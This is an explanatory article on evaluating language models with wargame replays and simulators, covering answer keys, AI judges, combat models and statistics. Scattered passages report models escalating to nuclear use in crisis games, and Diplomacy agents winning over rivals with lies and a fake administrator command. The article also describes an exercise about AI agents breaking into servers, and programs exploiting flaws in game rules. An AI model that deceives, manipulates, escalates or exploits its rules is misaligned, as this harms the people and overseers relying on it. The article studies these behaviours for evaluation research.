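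One of the more alarming results depends on a broad definition of aggression. Among human teams that had acted to calm the crisis in the first move, the probability of an aggressive action in the second was 0.65. It was 0.73 for GPT-4, 0.85 for GPT-3.5 and 0.86 for GPT-4o. In the list that Lamparth and colleagues published with the conference version, 12 of the 14 entries for the second move count as aggressive, including deterrence, defence and gathering intelligence. Only diplomacy and economic incentives count as calming. Lamparth and colleagues call the classification subjective. It is useful for comparing people with models but is weak evidence of how dangerous either was.

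### A comparison group is not an answer key

Lamparth and colleagues designed the game so that no action, including doing nothing, was best, so a difference between GPT-4o's choices and the experts' doesn't show that either was wrong. The experts are a comparison group whose choices show what these particular people did in this game. The sample leaned towards an American perspective, and Chinese officials might have chosen very differently.

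A test-maker who uses a wargame record as an answer key treats what people did as what they should have done. Suppose that 60 of 100 human teams hold fire, and the key is the majority's choice. People then average 60 percent on the question. A model that holds fire as often as people do also averages 60 percent, while one that always holds fire gets 100. Because the record doesn't show that holding fire was right, the second model's higher score shows only that it always agrees with the most common choice.

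Judging whether a decision was right requires a standard from outside the record, such as the laws of war or the players' instructions. For example, GPT-3.5 recommended firing at Chinese vessels more often when Lamparth and colleagues included the President's priorities in its briefing than when they left them out. That looks like a mistake regardless of what any human team did, because the priorities included avoiding escalation. This is arguable, though, since the first priority was protecting American service members.

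The rules of a MiaoSuan match define winning. Playing out each option many times would give a better answer than copying one winner's choice, but that answer would still be judged by the game's rules. A commander who refused to use a squad as bait could be marked wrong despite making the better military decision.

### What models reveal when they play

Interest in AI players grew after Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran nuclear crisis games between three leading language models. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games and made strategic nuclear threats in 76 percent. Panda and Reddie argue that such results are data about language models, not about how people would behave. They think it is a category error to treat a game without people as a substitute for a wargame, because wargaming is meant to study human judgement.

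They attribute the escalation to the slanted sample of strategic writing that the models learned from. The classic works on nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve at length, but far fewer discuss how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on adversaries believing them. Franker discussions happen in private and probably never reach the training data.

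League and Dawson suspect the design of the games instead. In their own games, two AI-controlled countries avoided war when the players set their own aims, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use followed when League and Dawson told that side to settle the border dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson can't say which difference from Payne's study mattered, because they ran each version only a few times and also let players write any move instead of choosing from a menu. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the aims and the format of the moves separately.

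This argument is less of a problem for WGSR-Bench than it might seem, because the benchmark is meant to produce data about models and the replays only supply the questions. It becomes a problem if someone treats a model's answers as a forecast of what human commanders would do, or treats moves by MiaoSuan's programs as evidence of human decisions. League and Dawson's games also suggest a way to check the benchmark. Test-makers could keep a position the same, change the stated objective from holding the village to preserving the force, and see whether the model's choice changes sensibly.

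League and Dawson agree with Panda and Reddie that games between models reveal more about models than about people, but they want to widen the definition of wargaming to include any decision-maker. They expect people and AI systems to make more decisions together in future. Games that pair people with AI may be more relevant to such decisions than games between people alone. However, the AI partners and opponents in the Chinese contests that Yin and colleagues described in 2023 were mostly hand-written programs, so they are a poor guide to how an officer would work with the language models that armed forces are now adopting.

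## How much of a game's strategic complexity survives in a single question?

A question shows only one moment of one match, and that would be true even if experienced commanders had played every match in MiaoSuan's archive. Yin and colleagues count 300 to 3,000 possible actions for a player at each decision point, in matches of up to 2,880 steps. The invented question about the village involves a single choice among four options.

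A random pick from 300 actions selects a particular one 0.3 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for a random pick from four options. The difference grows quickly with the length of a plan. Three consecutive decisions with 300 actions each allow 27 million sequences, not counting Blue's replies or dice rolls.

These figures exaggerate the loss, because many of the 300 actions are probably pointless or nearly identical. Developers of game-playing programs often reduce the number of choices themselves. Goodman and colleagues describe programs that choose among a few scripts, such as "take cover" or "seek high ground", and leave the detailed orders to the script. This can speed up learning or planning by orders of magnitude, but it makes the program less flexible. "Send the squad in on foot and keep the vehicle on the hill" is such a script, since it stands for many separate orders.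 Four options can therefore be a fair summary of a decision, but the test-maker has already done the summarizing that a player would have to do in a match.

### What a player does that a test-taker doesn't

At step 1,140, Red's player has to think of the drone unprompted. It hasn't flown all match, so a busy player could easily forget it. The drone appears in option C, so a model that would never have suggested it unprompted can still pick that option.

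The question also supplies information that a player has to look for. The test-maker included the last sighting of the tank because it seemed relevant, whereas a player would have had to notice the tank among everything else on the map and remember the sighting 120 steps later. A model can choose to scout by picking option C, but the question ends before it receives the drone's findings or has to use them.

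A player also has to deal with the consequences of earlier decisions. Once the squad leaves the hill, it is exposed, and turning back puts it at a disadvantage. In a test, the next question from the same replay starts from the recorded player's choices, not the model's, so a model can recommend caution at step 1,140 and a charge at step 1,200 without being penalized for the contradiction.

No opponent responds to the model's answer either. If the squad moves, Blue's player might fire at it, wait for the vehicle, or go round to the other side of the village. A question can require the model to predict Blue's next move, but Blue's player never adapts to that model's habits.

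Finally, a model answering a single question doesn't have to recover from its own errors. Two models might both choose well in 80 percent of the positions that sound play produces, but after one of its own mistakes, the first might still choose well 80 percent of the time and the second only 40 percent. They would get the same score on questions from well-played matches. In a long match, however, the second model's share of good choices, *p*, would settle at about 67 percent, the solution to *p* = 0.8*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*). A test can distinguish the two models only if it includes positions that follow mistakes, preferably the kind that language models make.

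Some evidence suggests that removing interaction changes how much better one model looks than another. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) had language models play Diplomacy, a board game about Europe before the First World War in which up to seven players negotiate and then give orders to their armies simultaneously. A model's score combined how long it survived, how much territory it held and how early it won. With negotiation, OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi-K2 by only 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. Without negotiation, it won by 3.1 points, a margin that is probably not due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect that good relations with its neighbours made o3 reluctant to attack them. But both margins are uncertain enough that the difference between them could also be chance.

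### What a question keeps

A question can preserve the position from the game, including the unequal forces, the earlier losses and the exact limits of what Red knew. Every model then gets the same position.

Testing one skill at a time can reveal differences that a win rate doesn't show. *Beyond Scaling* uses live play to compare text-only models with versions of the same models that can read images, and records how often each model's commands failed and what share of those failures came from spatial mistakes, such as misjudging a distance. Multiplying the two figures suggests that about 9 percent of the commands from the text-only GLM-4.6 failed for spatial reasons, compared with about 1.5 percent for its image-reading version. The image-reading version was also slower, taking 72 actions per game instead of 178. A win rate would combine the effects of better spatial judgement and slower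 play, whereas spatial questions from replays could measure the judgement alone, at low cost. They might also catch exceptions, such as the one pair out of four in which the image-reading version made about twice as many spatial mistakes.

But models don't always combine separate skills. A model may work out that the tank is in the wood when asked where it is, then ignore the tank when making a plan.

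### The answer-key problem

A replay records only one of the ways a game could have gone. In the invented match, the log shows where the tank was but not what Red should have done, because nobody played out the version in which Red flew the drone.

Suppose flying the drone first gives Red a 70 percent chance of winning from this position, and sending the squad first gives 40 percent. A test-maker who marks a move right if Red won and wrong if Red lost will mark the drone wrong in 30 percent of the games where players chose it, and the squad right in 40 percent of the games where they chose that.

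A common mistake, using only the matches Red won, makes this worse. Suppose the archive has 400 matches with this position, and Red's player flew the drone in 100 of them and sent the squad in 300. The drone is the better choice, because Red won 70 percent of the matches with the drone and 40 percent with the squad. But a test built only from Red's wins has 70 questions with the drone as the correct answer and 120 with the squad. A model that always chooses the drone scores 37 percent and one that always chooses the squad scores 63 percent, and adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't fix this.

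Comparing win rates over all 400 matches would show that the drone did better. But matches rarely reach exactly the same position, since players choose from hundreds of actions at each decision. The comparison could also mislead if stronger players tend to fly the drone, because they would win more often anyway.

The test-maker has four main sources for a key.

| Source of the key | What a right answer means | Main weakness |
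|---|---|---|
| The recorded player's move | The model agrees with that player | The player may have missed something better |
| The outcome of the match | The model agrees with someone who went on to win | Luck and later play also affect the result |
| A panel of experts | The model agrees with most of the panel | Experts cost money, disagree, and may share bad habits |
| A search engine | The model agrees with the best play a program can find | Few wargames have a program strong enough |

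The outcome of a match is especially weak evidence of whether a move in the middle was good. Another 660 steps follow Red's decision at step 1,140, and either side can lose through a later mistake. An expert panel can judge the decision without considering what happened afterward, and its disagreements show which questions have no accepted answer. Dropping those questions makes the answer key more reliable but the test easier, because disputed positions are often the hard ones.

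### Why chess has an engine to consult

A chess teacher who wants to know the best move can use a free program that plays better than any person. The program compares moves by searching through possible replies, and chess suits this method unusually well.

Goodman and colleagues put the largest number of actions available at one time at between a hundred and a thousand in chess and Go, and above ten billion in two commercial wargames. They probably count combinations of orders to many units, which would explain why their wargame figures are so much higher than MiaoSuan's.

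An attack in a wargame can lead to many different positions, depending on the damage to both sides and whether the units' morale holds, whereas a chess move leads to exactly one. A wargame program also has to allow for every place a hidden tank could be, while chess players see the whole board. According to *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024), a thesis on programs for combat simulations, searching ahead quickly becomes intractable as the number of options and the search depth increase. Methods that sample some of the possibilities help, but they still need a lot of computation.

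Search also needs software that can copy a position and play on from it very fast. Goodman and colleagues call this a key factor in how hard a game is for AI, and in 2020 they found no existing framework that supported wargames adequately. They estimated that one training run of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, cost over $250,000. They put the StarCraft work at several million dollars, including the developers' pay. Few wargames have enough players to attract that much funding.

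A program can play a game well despite hidden information. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for Generals.io, an online strategy game in which each player sees only the cells near their own territory. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the program beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. But Generals.io has simple rules and no dice in its fights, and the simulator used for training can play over 40 million turns per second. A slow, complicated simulator may therefore be a bigger obstacle for wargames than hidden units.

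Even a very strong engine might not find a single right answer. In games with hidden information, the best strategy can be to vary your choices, as in rock-paper-scissors. If Red always flew the drone first, Blue would learn to hide from it. A fair answer key would then have to credit more than one option.

### When an AI marks the plan

A model asked for a written plan has to find its own options, but the plan then needs grading. WGSR-Bench uses an AI judge, and recent studies show that such judges often grade the same answer inconsistently.

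*Rating Roulette* (2025) had AI models judge the same material several times. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversation tasks, the most consistent judge reached the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3 percent of cases. Two judges were consistent when rating the coherence of summaries but erratic when rating their fluency, so the ratings WGSR-Bench's judge gives for five qualities may not be equally reliable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found 86 percent consistency within a judge at a temperature (the setting for random variation) of 1.0, and 76 percent agreement between different judges.

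A judge can give the same wrong answer every time, so *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures how well judges agree with themselves separately from how well they agree with people.

Wargame umpires have faced a version of this problem for two centuries. Prussian umpires of the 1820s used tables and dice, but by the 1870s many had switched to their own judgement because the rules were too slow. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) tested whether the choice between rules and judgement also matters for AI judges.

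The test used 378 actions from nine games of a crisis exercise. The exercise concerned an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The players followed a script. For each action, the player states the odds of success, the adjudicator sets a target number, and a roll of a 20-sided die, plus or minus a modifier, has to reach it. Epstein kept the actions and die rolls the same and compared four methods of adjudication:

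- **Fixed rules:** a rulebook calculates the target from the player's stated odds, and the modifier mainly from the number of arguments for and against.
- **Adjusted rules:** an AI judge starts from the rulebook's numbers and may change them within limits, giving reasons.
- **Free judgement:** an AI judge sets the numbers without a rulebook.
- **Panel:** four AI judges from different developers each judge freely, and the median decides.

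In one example, the player claims a 60 percent chance and the die shows 10. The rulebook sets a target of 9 and adds 2 to the roll, so the action succeeds. Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging freely, sets a target of 12 and adds nothing, so the action fails.

Epstein then had two of the judges rule on the same actions again. The table shows how many outcomes changed.

| Judge | Adjusted rules | Free judgement |
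|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

The difference is large, though its direction is expected because a judge that starts from a given number has less room to vary. Replacing one judge with the other changed 7.7 percent of outcomes under adjusted rules and 17.5 percent under free judgement. That is only about three points more than the judges' own inconsistency would produce, and nine games are too few to confirm even those three points. Under free judgement, running the same judge twice changed nearly as many outcomes as switching to a competitor's judge.

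The panel changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the total number of successes rose by only eight, because 24 outcomes changed from failure to success and 16 the other way. A benchmark's average could be just as steady while the marks for individual answers change.

Conclusions that depend on only a few rulings are less reliable. One of the exercise's published findings rested on 15 rulings, and the number of games that supported it changed every time a judge repeated its work. Another rested on 190 rulings, and only one repeat affected it, in one game out of nine. The policy part of WGSR-Bench has about 13 questions per type of decision, so a score for one type would be much less stable than the overall score.

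Disagreement among the judges also didn't predict which of the panel's rulings would differ from the rulebook's. The judges could report uncertainty, but none did in 1,511 rulings.

Epstein measured stability rather than accuracy because the exercise has no right answers, and no human umpires ruled on the same actions. A judge that always set the target at 10 would be perfectly stable but useless. Epstein runs a consultancy that could profit if more people used these methods.

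The main uncertainty is whether the result carries over to replay-based tests, because these judges decided whether actions succeeded rather than marking essays against a rubric (a list of scoring criteria). Epstein argues that the usual arrangement, in which the judge reads a rubric and chooses a score, is closest to free judgement, but hasn't tested this. WGSR-Bench's judge also has a reference answer, which might make its scores more consistent.

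Epstein recommends that software check everything it can, that the judge handle the rest, and that the test-maker report how much of the score depends on the judge. This should suit wargames well. In the village example, software could check that Red's orders are legal and that the squad can reach the village before step 1,800.

### Restarting from a recorded position

To find out whether a plan would work, the test-maker can restart the match at step 1,140 and have two programs play it out many times, instead of asking a judge.

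When two options have similar win rates, it takes many runs to tell which is better. If choosing the drone wins 70 percent of the time and choosing the squad wins 40 percent, 20 runs of each are barely enough to tell them apart, because the 30-point difference has a margin of error of 29 points. Telling a 55 percent option from a 50 percent one takes about 760 runs of each.

Restarting also requires an exact copy of the position, and Generals.io provides good evidence that software can rebuild one. A Generals.io replay stores little more than the starting board and the list of moves. Straka and colleagues ran 10,000 ranked games, containing 6.3 million moves over 3.9 million turns, through their own simulator and compared the results with the game's official engine. The two programs agreed on the owner and army size of every cell after every turn. The check takes about 15 minutes on a laptop.

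The check applies to the version of the game that was live on 20 September 2026. A later rule change could make old replays unusable, so anyone who keeps an archive should also keep the software that produced it. The same moves in Generals.io always lead to the same position, but wargames use dice, so their replays have to include the rolls or the full state at each step. MiaoSuan's replays contain detailed data on every unit in every frame, which is promising, but Yin and colleagues report no check of this kind.

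Rebuilding what happened is easier than finding out what would have happened. Once Red flies the drone, Blue's recorded moves no longer apply, because Blue's player was responding to the squad. A program has to choose the moves from there, so the result depends on how that program plays as well as on the platform's rules. Each program must see only what its own side could see. Otherwise, plans that work only if Red knows where the tank is will score too high.

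Duffy and colleagues replay one phase of a Diplomacy game 30 to 120 times under different conditions, a method they call Critical State Analysis. This requires processing about one-eightieth as much text as the same number of full games. An experiment with 120 replays costs less than $10, compared with $15 to $250 for testing one model in 20 full games.

In their main example, Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which every other country considered Turkey an enemy. The model playing Turkey had one negotiation phase to improve relations, using an assigned method of persuasion. They ran 20 trials for each method, with three models as Turkey and a small model, Mistral-Small, as all the other countries. Lies worked 11 percent of the time, and a fake administrator's command telling the recipient to obey worked 31 percent of the time. Appeals to reason, empathy and fairness hardly ever worked.

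A multiple-choice question about the best message to send couldn't have shown this, because the result depends on how the recipients respond. But the experiment stops after one phase, so it doesn't show whether the friendlier countries left Turkey alone afterwards. The results may also reflect Mistral-Small's weaknesses, since it played every recipient.

Duffy and colleagues also used short replays to improve the instructions they gave the models, and they have some evidence from longer play for this use. With the most aggressive instructions, another small model, Devstral-Small, won nine games out of ten instead of three, a difference that is unlikely to be luck even with so few games.

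### Playing the whole game

Live play restores what a question removes, including time pressure. STAR, the benchmark in *Beyond Scaling*, has a turn-based mode, in which models can think for as long as they like, and a real-time mode, in which models that think longer act less often. The win rates below are for five models that played in both modes. "Thinking" models write out long reasoning before they act, and "Instruct" models answer more directly.

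| Model | Turn-based | Real-time |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 0.23 | 0.73 |

Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from first of 14 models in one mode to seventeenth of 18 in the other. The two modes had different opponents, so their win rates aren't directly comparable. But the two versions of Qwen3-30B changed places, and different opponents are unlikely to explain a reversal that large.

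*Beyond Scaling* calls this a "strategy–execution gap" and concludes that planning and execution are distinct abilities. A simpler explanation is that the thinking models were too slow. In a separate comparison, the Instruct version of Qwen3-30B took 492 actions per game and the Thinking version took 95. Speed also depends on hardware, and the paper attributes part of GLM-4.6's success to fast servers. The real-time scores therefore measure both the model and the hardware running it. They are useful for choosing a system to work under time pressure, but they are poor evidence about reasoning. An untimed question doesn't detect slowness at all, although a time limit on each question would catch some of it.

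Results from live play can be hard to interpret in other ways, as a small experiment on MiaoSuan shows. Yin and colleagues had Zhipu's language model play 16 scenarios against the platform's demonstration programs. The model set objectives, and hand-written rules turned them into moves. Averaged over the scenarios, it won 63 percent of its games as Red and 19 percent as Blue. In one scenario it won every game as Red and none as Blue.

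Yin and colleagues conclude that language models are at an early stage in strategic reasoning. But the same model played both sides, so the difference between its results as Red and as Blue must come largely from the unequal scenarios or from the strength of the two demonstration programs. The hand-written rules may also have limited what the model could do. Matches between the two demonstration programs would provide a baseline. If the Red program beat the Blue program 80 percent of the time, a model that won 19 percent of its games as Blue would be playing about as well as the Blue program.

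## What can go wrong when every question comes from one simulation platform?

Having a language model play whole games on MiaoSuan avoids the answer-key problem, but the result still applies only to MiaoSuan. Results from the 1,208 questions in WGSR-Bench have the same limit. The questions share one set of rules, one combat model, one set of map symbols and one community of players, so they can also share faults. A platform artefact is a regularity caused by one platform's rules, data or player habits rather than by conflict in general. It can lower the score of a model that doesn't know the platform and raise the score of one that has learned its quirks.

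### Unfamiliar rules and symbols

Players on MiaoSuan have to recognise units from map symbols and know how each kind of terrain affects play. A model that mistakes a tank's symbol for a lorry's may plan sensibly for the wrong type of enemy unit, and its low score will seem to reflect bad planning.

WGSR-Bench comes close to measuring this problem with two groups of situational awareness questions, one on terrain and battlefield conditions and the other on identifying units. Yin and colleagues report that Doubao-v1, the best of the four models on the situational awareness part, scored 57.9 on terrain and 59.3 on units, compared with 72.1 and 81.9 for people. If a position depends on three units, and a model has an independent 59 percent chance of identifying each, it will identify all three 21 percent of the time.

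The policy questions also rely on a map, and the paper doesn't report whether the models tested on them could read its symbols. Misreading the map may therefore be part of the reason GPT-4.1 did worse than skilled people. The volunteers from gaming communities may have already known the symbols.

Bean and colleagues recommend testing any background knowledge that a benchmark requires but isn't meant to measure, and adjusting the scores for it. For a wargame, the test-maker could give everyone a rule sheet with the symbols, ask a dozen questions about it, and report those results next to the strategy scores.

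Language models seem able to follow unfamiliar rules once the rules are explained to them. In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), 15 models played each other at a small strategy game in which each side tries to destroy the other's base. The prompt explained the rules, and the software rejected 295 of the models' 5,258 actions as illegal. In about 58 percent of these cases, the model had lost track of the game, for instance by ordering a unit that no longer existed. At most 2.4 percent of all actions therefore broke the rules themselves. But this game has only a few kinds of unit, and obeying a rule is easier than working out how it should affect a plan.

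### The combat model

A platform's combat model is the set of tables and formulas that determine the result of an attack. Its numbers can change which answer is right. In the invented match, suppose Red wins 80 percent of the time if the squad survives the tank's first shot and 20 percent if it doesn't. If Red flies the drone first, it wins 70 percent of the time.

| Chance that the shot destroys the squad | Red's chance of winning if it sends the squad | Better choice |
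|---|---|---|
| Two in three | 40% | Drone |
| One in six | 70% | Neither |
| One in ten | 74% | Squad |

Nothing in the question about the village tells a model which of these numbers the designers chose.

Designers don't always choose a simulation's parameters for realism. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich et al., 2021) describes a brigade's attack recreated in StarCraft II for the US Army Research Laboratory. The designers took weapon ranges from public sources but estimated how much damage units could inflict and survive, and their guiding principle was to keep the fight challenging for both sides.

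Analysts have worried about combat models for decades. In 1980 GAO, the US government's audit office, called the scientific understanding of conventional war "relatively primitive". The best-known critique is *The Base of Sand Problem* (Davis and Blumenthal, 1991), a paper for the research organisation RAND. Davis and Blumenthal, who had both built such models, argued that the US Defense Department was coming to depend on models that often stood on "a base of sand", because it cared much more about computing technology than about whether the models' assumptions were true.

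Several of Davis and Blumenthal's examples are about wargames for senior officers. Some games divided the map into large hexagons and gave each one the average terrain of its region, so officers wrongly learned that certain regions were impenetrable. Officers also learned that an attack fails without a big advantage in numbers, because the models underestimated the effects of surprise, speed and flanking moves. In real battles, they write, the raw ratio of forces has had no relationship to the outcome, and a pattern appears only after analysts adjust for terrain, preparation, training and similar factors. An answer key based on one of those games could have marked a sound plan of attack as wrong.

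They also found that military organisations sometimes accepted a new model because it produced the same results as the old one, only faster. When policymakers asked in 1989 how small NATO's forces could safely become, analysts' estimates ranged from 15 to 45 divisions.

This criticism is 35 years old, and MiaoSuan's combat model may be much better than the ones it describes. But Yin and colleagues don't compare MiaoSuan's results with any real battle. Specialists still argue about the criticism. The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) revived it, and three analysts published a partial rebuttal in the journal *Phalanx* in December 2018, according to the institute. The institute specialises in data from historical battles, so it has an interest in persuading people that models need more of that data.

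A simulator with unrealistic combat rules can still test reasoning, just as chess can, if the player knows the rules. When a question omits them, an AI model has to rely on what it knows about real tanks, and a model that knows more about real combat could score lower. Test-makers can prevent this by stating the relevant numbers in the question. If they also want to claim realism, they can replay each position under several plausible combat tables and keep only the questions whose best answer stays the same.

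### Winning through flaws in the rules

Even players who know all the rules may win in ways the designers never intended. The classic case is EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat of Stanford University that won a national wargame championship in 1981 (Johnson, 1984, *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*). In the game, Traveller, players design a fleet of spaceships within an imaginary budget of a trillion credits. A fleet can have up to 100 ships, and each design involves some 50 factors.

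Lenat had never played Traveller. He gave EURISKO descriptions of 146 concepts from the game, and over several weeks it simulated about 10,000 battles, adjusting its fleets after each one. Most human entrants built about 20 agile, lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In EURISKO's first match, the opponent sank 50 of these ships but lost 19 of its own 20.

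EURISKO also had a tiny, unarmed ship that practically no enemy could hit. The idea came from a simulated battle in which a lifeboat survived round after round while the rest of the fleet was destroyed. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and announced the final version only a week or so before the tournament, but EURISKO won again. They then told Lenat they would end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time.

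Lenat credited himself with 60 percent of the first win and EURISKO with 40 percent, because he had weeded out its mistakes and encouraged its better ideas. It is also debatable how much of the winning fleet exploited a flaw. Choosing many cheap, tough ships over a few expensive ones could be a sound strategy outside the game. The lifeboat is more clearly an artefact of the rules, since it presumably depended on how they calculated hits. Lenat later called any finite set of rules "a very incomplete approximation of reality", a remark quoted in Koster's *How David Beats Goliath*. He thought the other entrants had filled the gaps in the rules with realistic assumptions, which EURISKO lacked the real-world knowledge to do.

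Goecks and colleagues met the same problem in a military setting. In an early experiment, a program that learned by trial and error sent armoured vehicles across terrain that should have been impassable, because the simulator failed to stop them. They warn that people often notice such tricks only after training, when they study what the program does.

A replay-based test is vulnerable to tricks because its answer key may come from the winner's move. Tournament players and the developers who enter programs have a strong incentive to look for tricks. If a trick works, the archive will contain many victories that depend on it.

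Experience with Traveller suggests that changing the rules isn't enough, because the new rules will have gaps too. Goecks and colleagues point out that learning programs can help find a simulator's flaws. Before writing any questions, a test-maker could train a program to win on the platform by any means, ask experienced officers which of its methods are absurd, and discard replays that use them.

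Rules can also produce behaviour that looks like a personality trait. In *Age of LLM*, 46 of the 54 matches ended with a nuclear launch, and the loser never launched in any of them. Ricci calls the pattern "largely mechanical", because launches are secret until the turn ends, so the loser had no warning. A test-maker who labelled those losers as risk-averse, for opponent-modelling questions like the ones in WGSR-Bench, would be attributing to the players a pattern that came largely from the rules.

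Small changes to the rules can alter such patterns. All 18 matches under the game's early rules ended in a nuclear victory. After Ricci halved the strength of the bases, so that two tank hits could destroy one, 28 of 36 matches ended that way. Other rules and the model pairings also changed, so the weaker bases may not explain the whole difference.

### Shared habits and templates

Players on one platform learn from each other, so they may develop the same habits. Suppose a test has 40 questions about where Blue's tank is near the same village, and the answer to 30 of them is the north wood because MiaoSuan players like to hide tanks there. A model that always answers "the north wood" will score 75 percent without reading the positions. The same answer could fail completely on a platform with different players.

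Question templates can give answers away too. Someone who has to write 1,208 questions will probably reuse the same wording and fill in the details from each replay. If they describe the recorded move precisely and make up three vaguer alternatives, a model can answer correctly by always picking the most precise option.

A single line in a shared prompt can affect the results of every match. *Age of LLM* used a prompt in all 54 matches that included two pieces of tactical advice, one of them to scout early with a drone. Ricci later removed both and warns that they may have inflated the models' use of drones and tanks.

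Nobody has published a check for such clues in WGSR-Bench. The models of 2025 did so badly on its opponent questions that they can't have found many there, but newer models might. Two simple tests would help:

- Show a model only the answer options, without the question or the position. If it does better than guessing, the options contain clues.
- Show it the scenario and the question but hide the units' positions. If it still does well, it is probably relying on players' habits.

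Bean and colleagues note that language models are sensitive to small changes in wording, so test-makers can also shuffle the options and write each question in several ways.

### The scenario and the side

The agent that Yin and colleagues built on Zhipu's language model shows how much a result can depend on the choice of scenario. The table breaks down its wins and losses by scenario and side. All are multiples of 10 percent, which suggests ten games per side.

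| Scenario | Games won as Red | Games won as Blue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2120331196 | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| 2020331196 | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| 2030331196 | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| 2120531121 | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| 2140131194 | 70% | 0% | 35% |
| 2010131194 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2120131194 | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| 2010141294 | 30% | 60% | 45% |
| 2010211129 | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| 2010431153 | 50% | 40% | 45% |
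| 2130511321 | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| 2230631192 | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| 2030111194 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 2130511421 | 100% | 10% | 55% |
| 2010441253 | 100% | 30% | 65% |
| 2110431653 | 70% | 60% | 65% |
| All | 63% | 19% | 41% |

(The paper gives the average for scenario 2130511321 as 50 percent, which is a slip.)

The agent did 44 points better as Red than as Blue. If the 16 scenarios are treated as a sample, the 95 percent margin of error is about 21 points, so the difference is large but imprecise. The agent did better as Red in 14 scenarios and equally well on both sides in one.

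A tester could therefore change the agent's overall score just by changing the mix of sides. The agent would win 52 percent of its games if it played three as Red for every one as Blue, and 30 percent if that ratio were reversed.

The agent's results also depend on the scenario. The three scenarios whose numbers end in 331196 have the three lowest averages, and the shared ending may mean that they are versions of one another. The agent averaged 17 percent on those three and 58 percent on the three whose numbers end in 53. Luck in samples of ten games would account for only about 30 percent of the variance between the 16 averages.

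These results come from live play, and scores on questions might depend less on the scenario. Yin and colleagues don't report how many of their questions take Red's side. Publishing scores by scenario and side would show how much the choice of each matters. Where a position allows it, the test-maker could also ask one question from each side.

### How much information is in 1,208 questions?

Questions from the same scenario share a map, forces and a time limit, so a model that misunderstands the map may get several of them wrong at once. Five questions of this kind provide less information than five from different scenarios. Statisticians express the loss as a design effect:

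design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Here *m* is the number of questions per scenario, and *r* is the correlation between a model's results on two questions from the same scenario. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative.

If the 1,208 questions are spread evenly over MiaoSuan's 225 scenarios, each scenario has about 5.4 questions (*m*). With an assumed correlation (*r*) of 0.2 between results on questions from the same scenario, the design effect is 1.87, and the questions provide as much information as 645 independent ones. For a score near 50 percent, the margin of error rises from 2.8 points to 3.9.

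The value of *r* is unknown because estimating it requires results for individual questions. As a rough comparison, assuming ten games per side, the correlation between two of the agent's games is about 0.05 if they share a scenario and about 0.4 if they share both scenario and side. At those values of *r*, the 1,208 questions would be equivalent to 991 and 440 independent ones, respectively.

An uneven spread of questions across scenarios would be worse. If all the questions came from only 20 scenarios, an *r* of 0.2 would make them equivalent to just 94 independent questions. Adding new scenarios helps much more than adding questions from the same ones. With a fixed set of scenarios, the equivalent number of independent questions can't exceed the number of scenarios divided by *r*, which is 1,125 for 225 scenarios and an *r* of 0.2.

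Few AI evaluations include calculations of this kind. Only 16 percent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Why more questions can't fix the platform

The platform has the same effect as the scenario, one level up. A model's average score varies with the choice of platforms, scenarios and questions, and a simple formula adds up the three sources:

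variance of the average score = *a*/*P* + *b*/*S* + *c*/*N*

*P*, *S* and *N* are the total numbers of platforms, scenarios and questions. The letters *a*, *b* and *c* stand for how much results vary between platforms, between scenarios on one platform, and between questions in one scenario.

For a score of 50 percent and an *r* of 0.2, *b* is 0.05 and *c* is 0.20. Nobody has measured how much a model's true score typically differs from one platform to another, so this example uses an invented figure of about 8 points, which makes *a* 0.08², or 0.0064.

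| Platforms | Scenarios | Questions | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 | 1,208 | 16.1 points |
| 1 | 2,250 | 12,080 | 15.7 points |
| 2 | 225 | 1,208 | 11.7 points |
| 5 | 225 | 1,208 | 8.0 points |

Using ten times as many scenarios and questions barely helps, because *a*/*P* stays at 0.0064 while there is only one platform. Spreading the same total number of questions across more platforms helps a lot.

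With one platform, the test-maker also cannot estimate *a*, because every score includes the same platform's influence, leaving nothing to compare it with. In this example, the test-maker would calculate a margin of 3.9 points from the scenarios and questions alone, but the real margin is 16.1. A second platform allows only a very rough estimate, because the true spread could be anywhere from about half to 32 times the estimated value.

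Using a single platform adds no error if the only goal is to measure performance on MiaoSuan. It also matters less for comparing models. If every model scores 10 points lower on MiaoSuan than on another platform, the ranking stays the same. The ranking could still be misleading if MiaoSuan's questions suit one model better than another, perhaps because that model has seen more Chinese wargame material in training.

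The formula also assumes that platforms are a random sample from some larger group, which they aren't. Designers copy from each other, and an error that all the platforms share won't average out.

### Who can see the replays?

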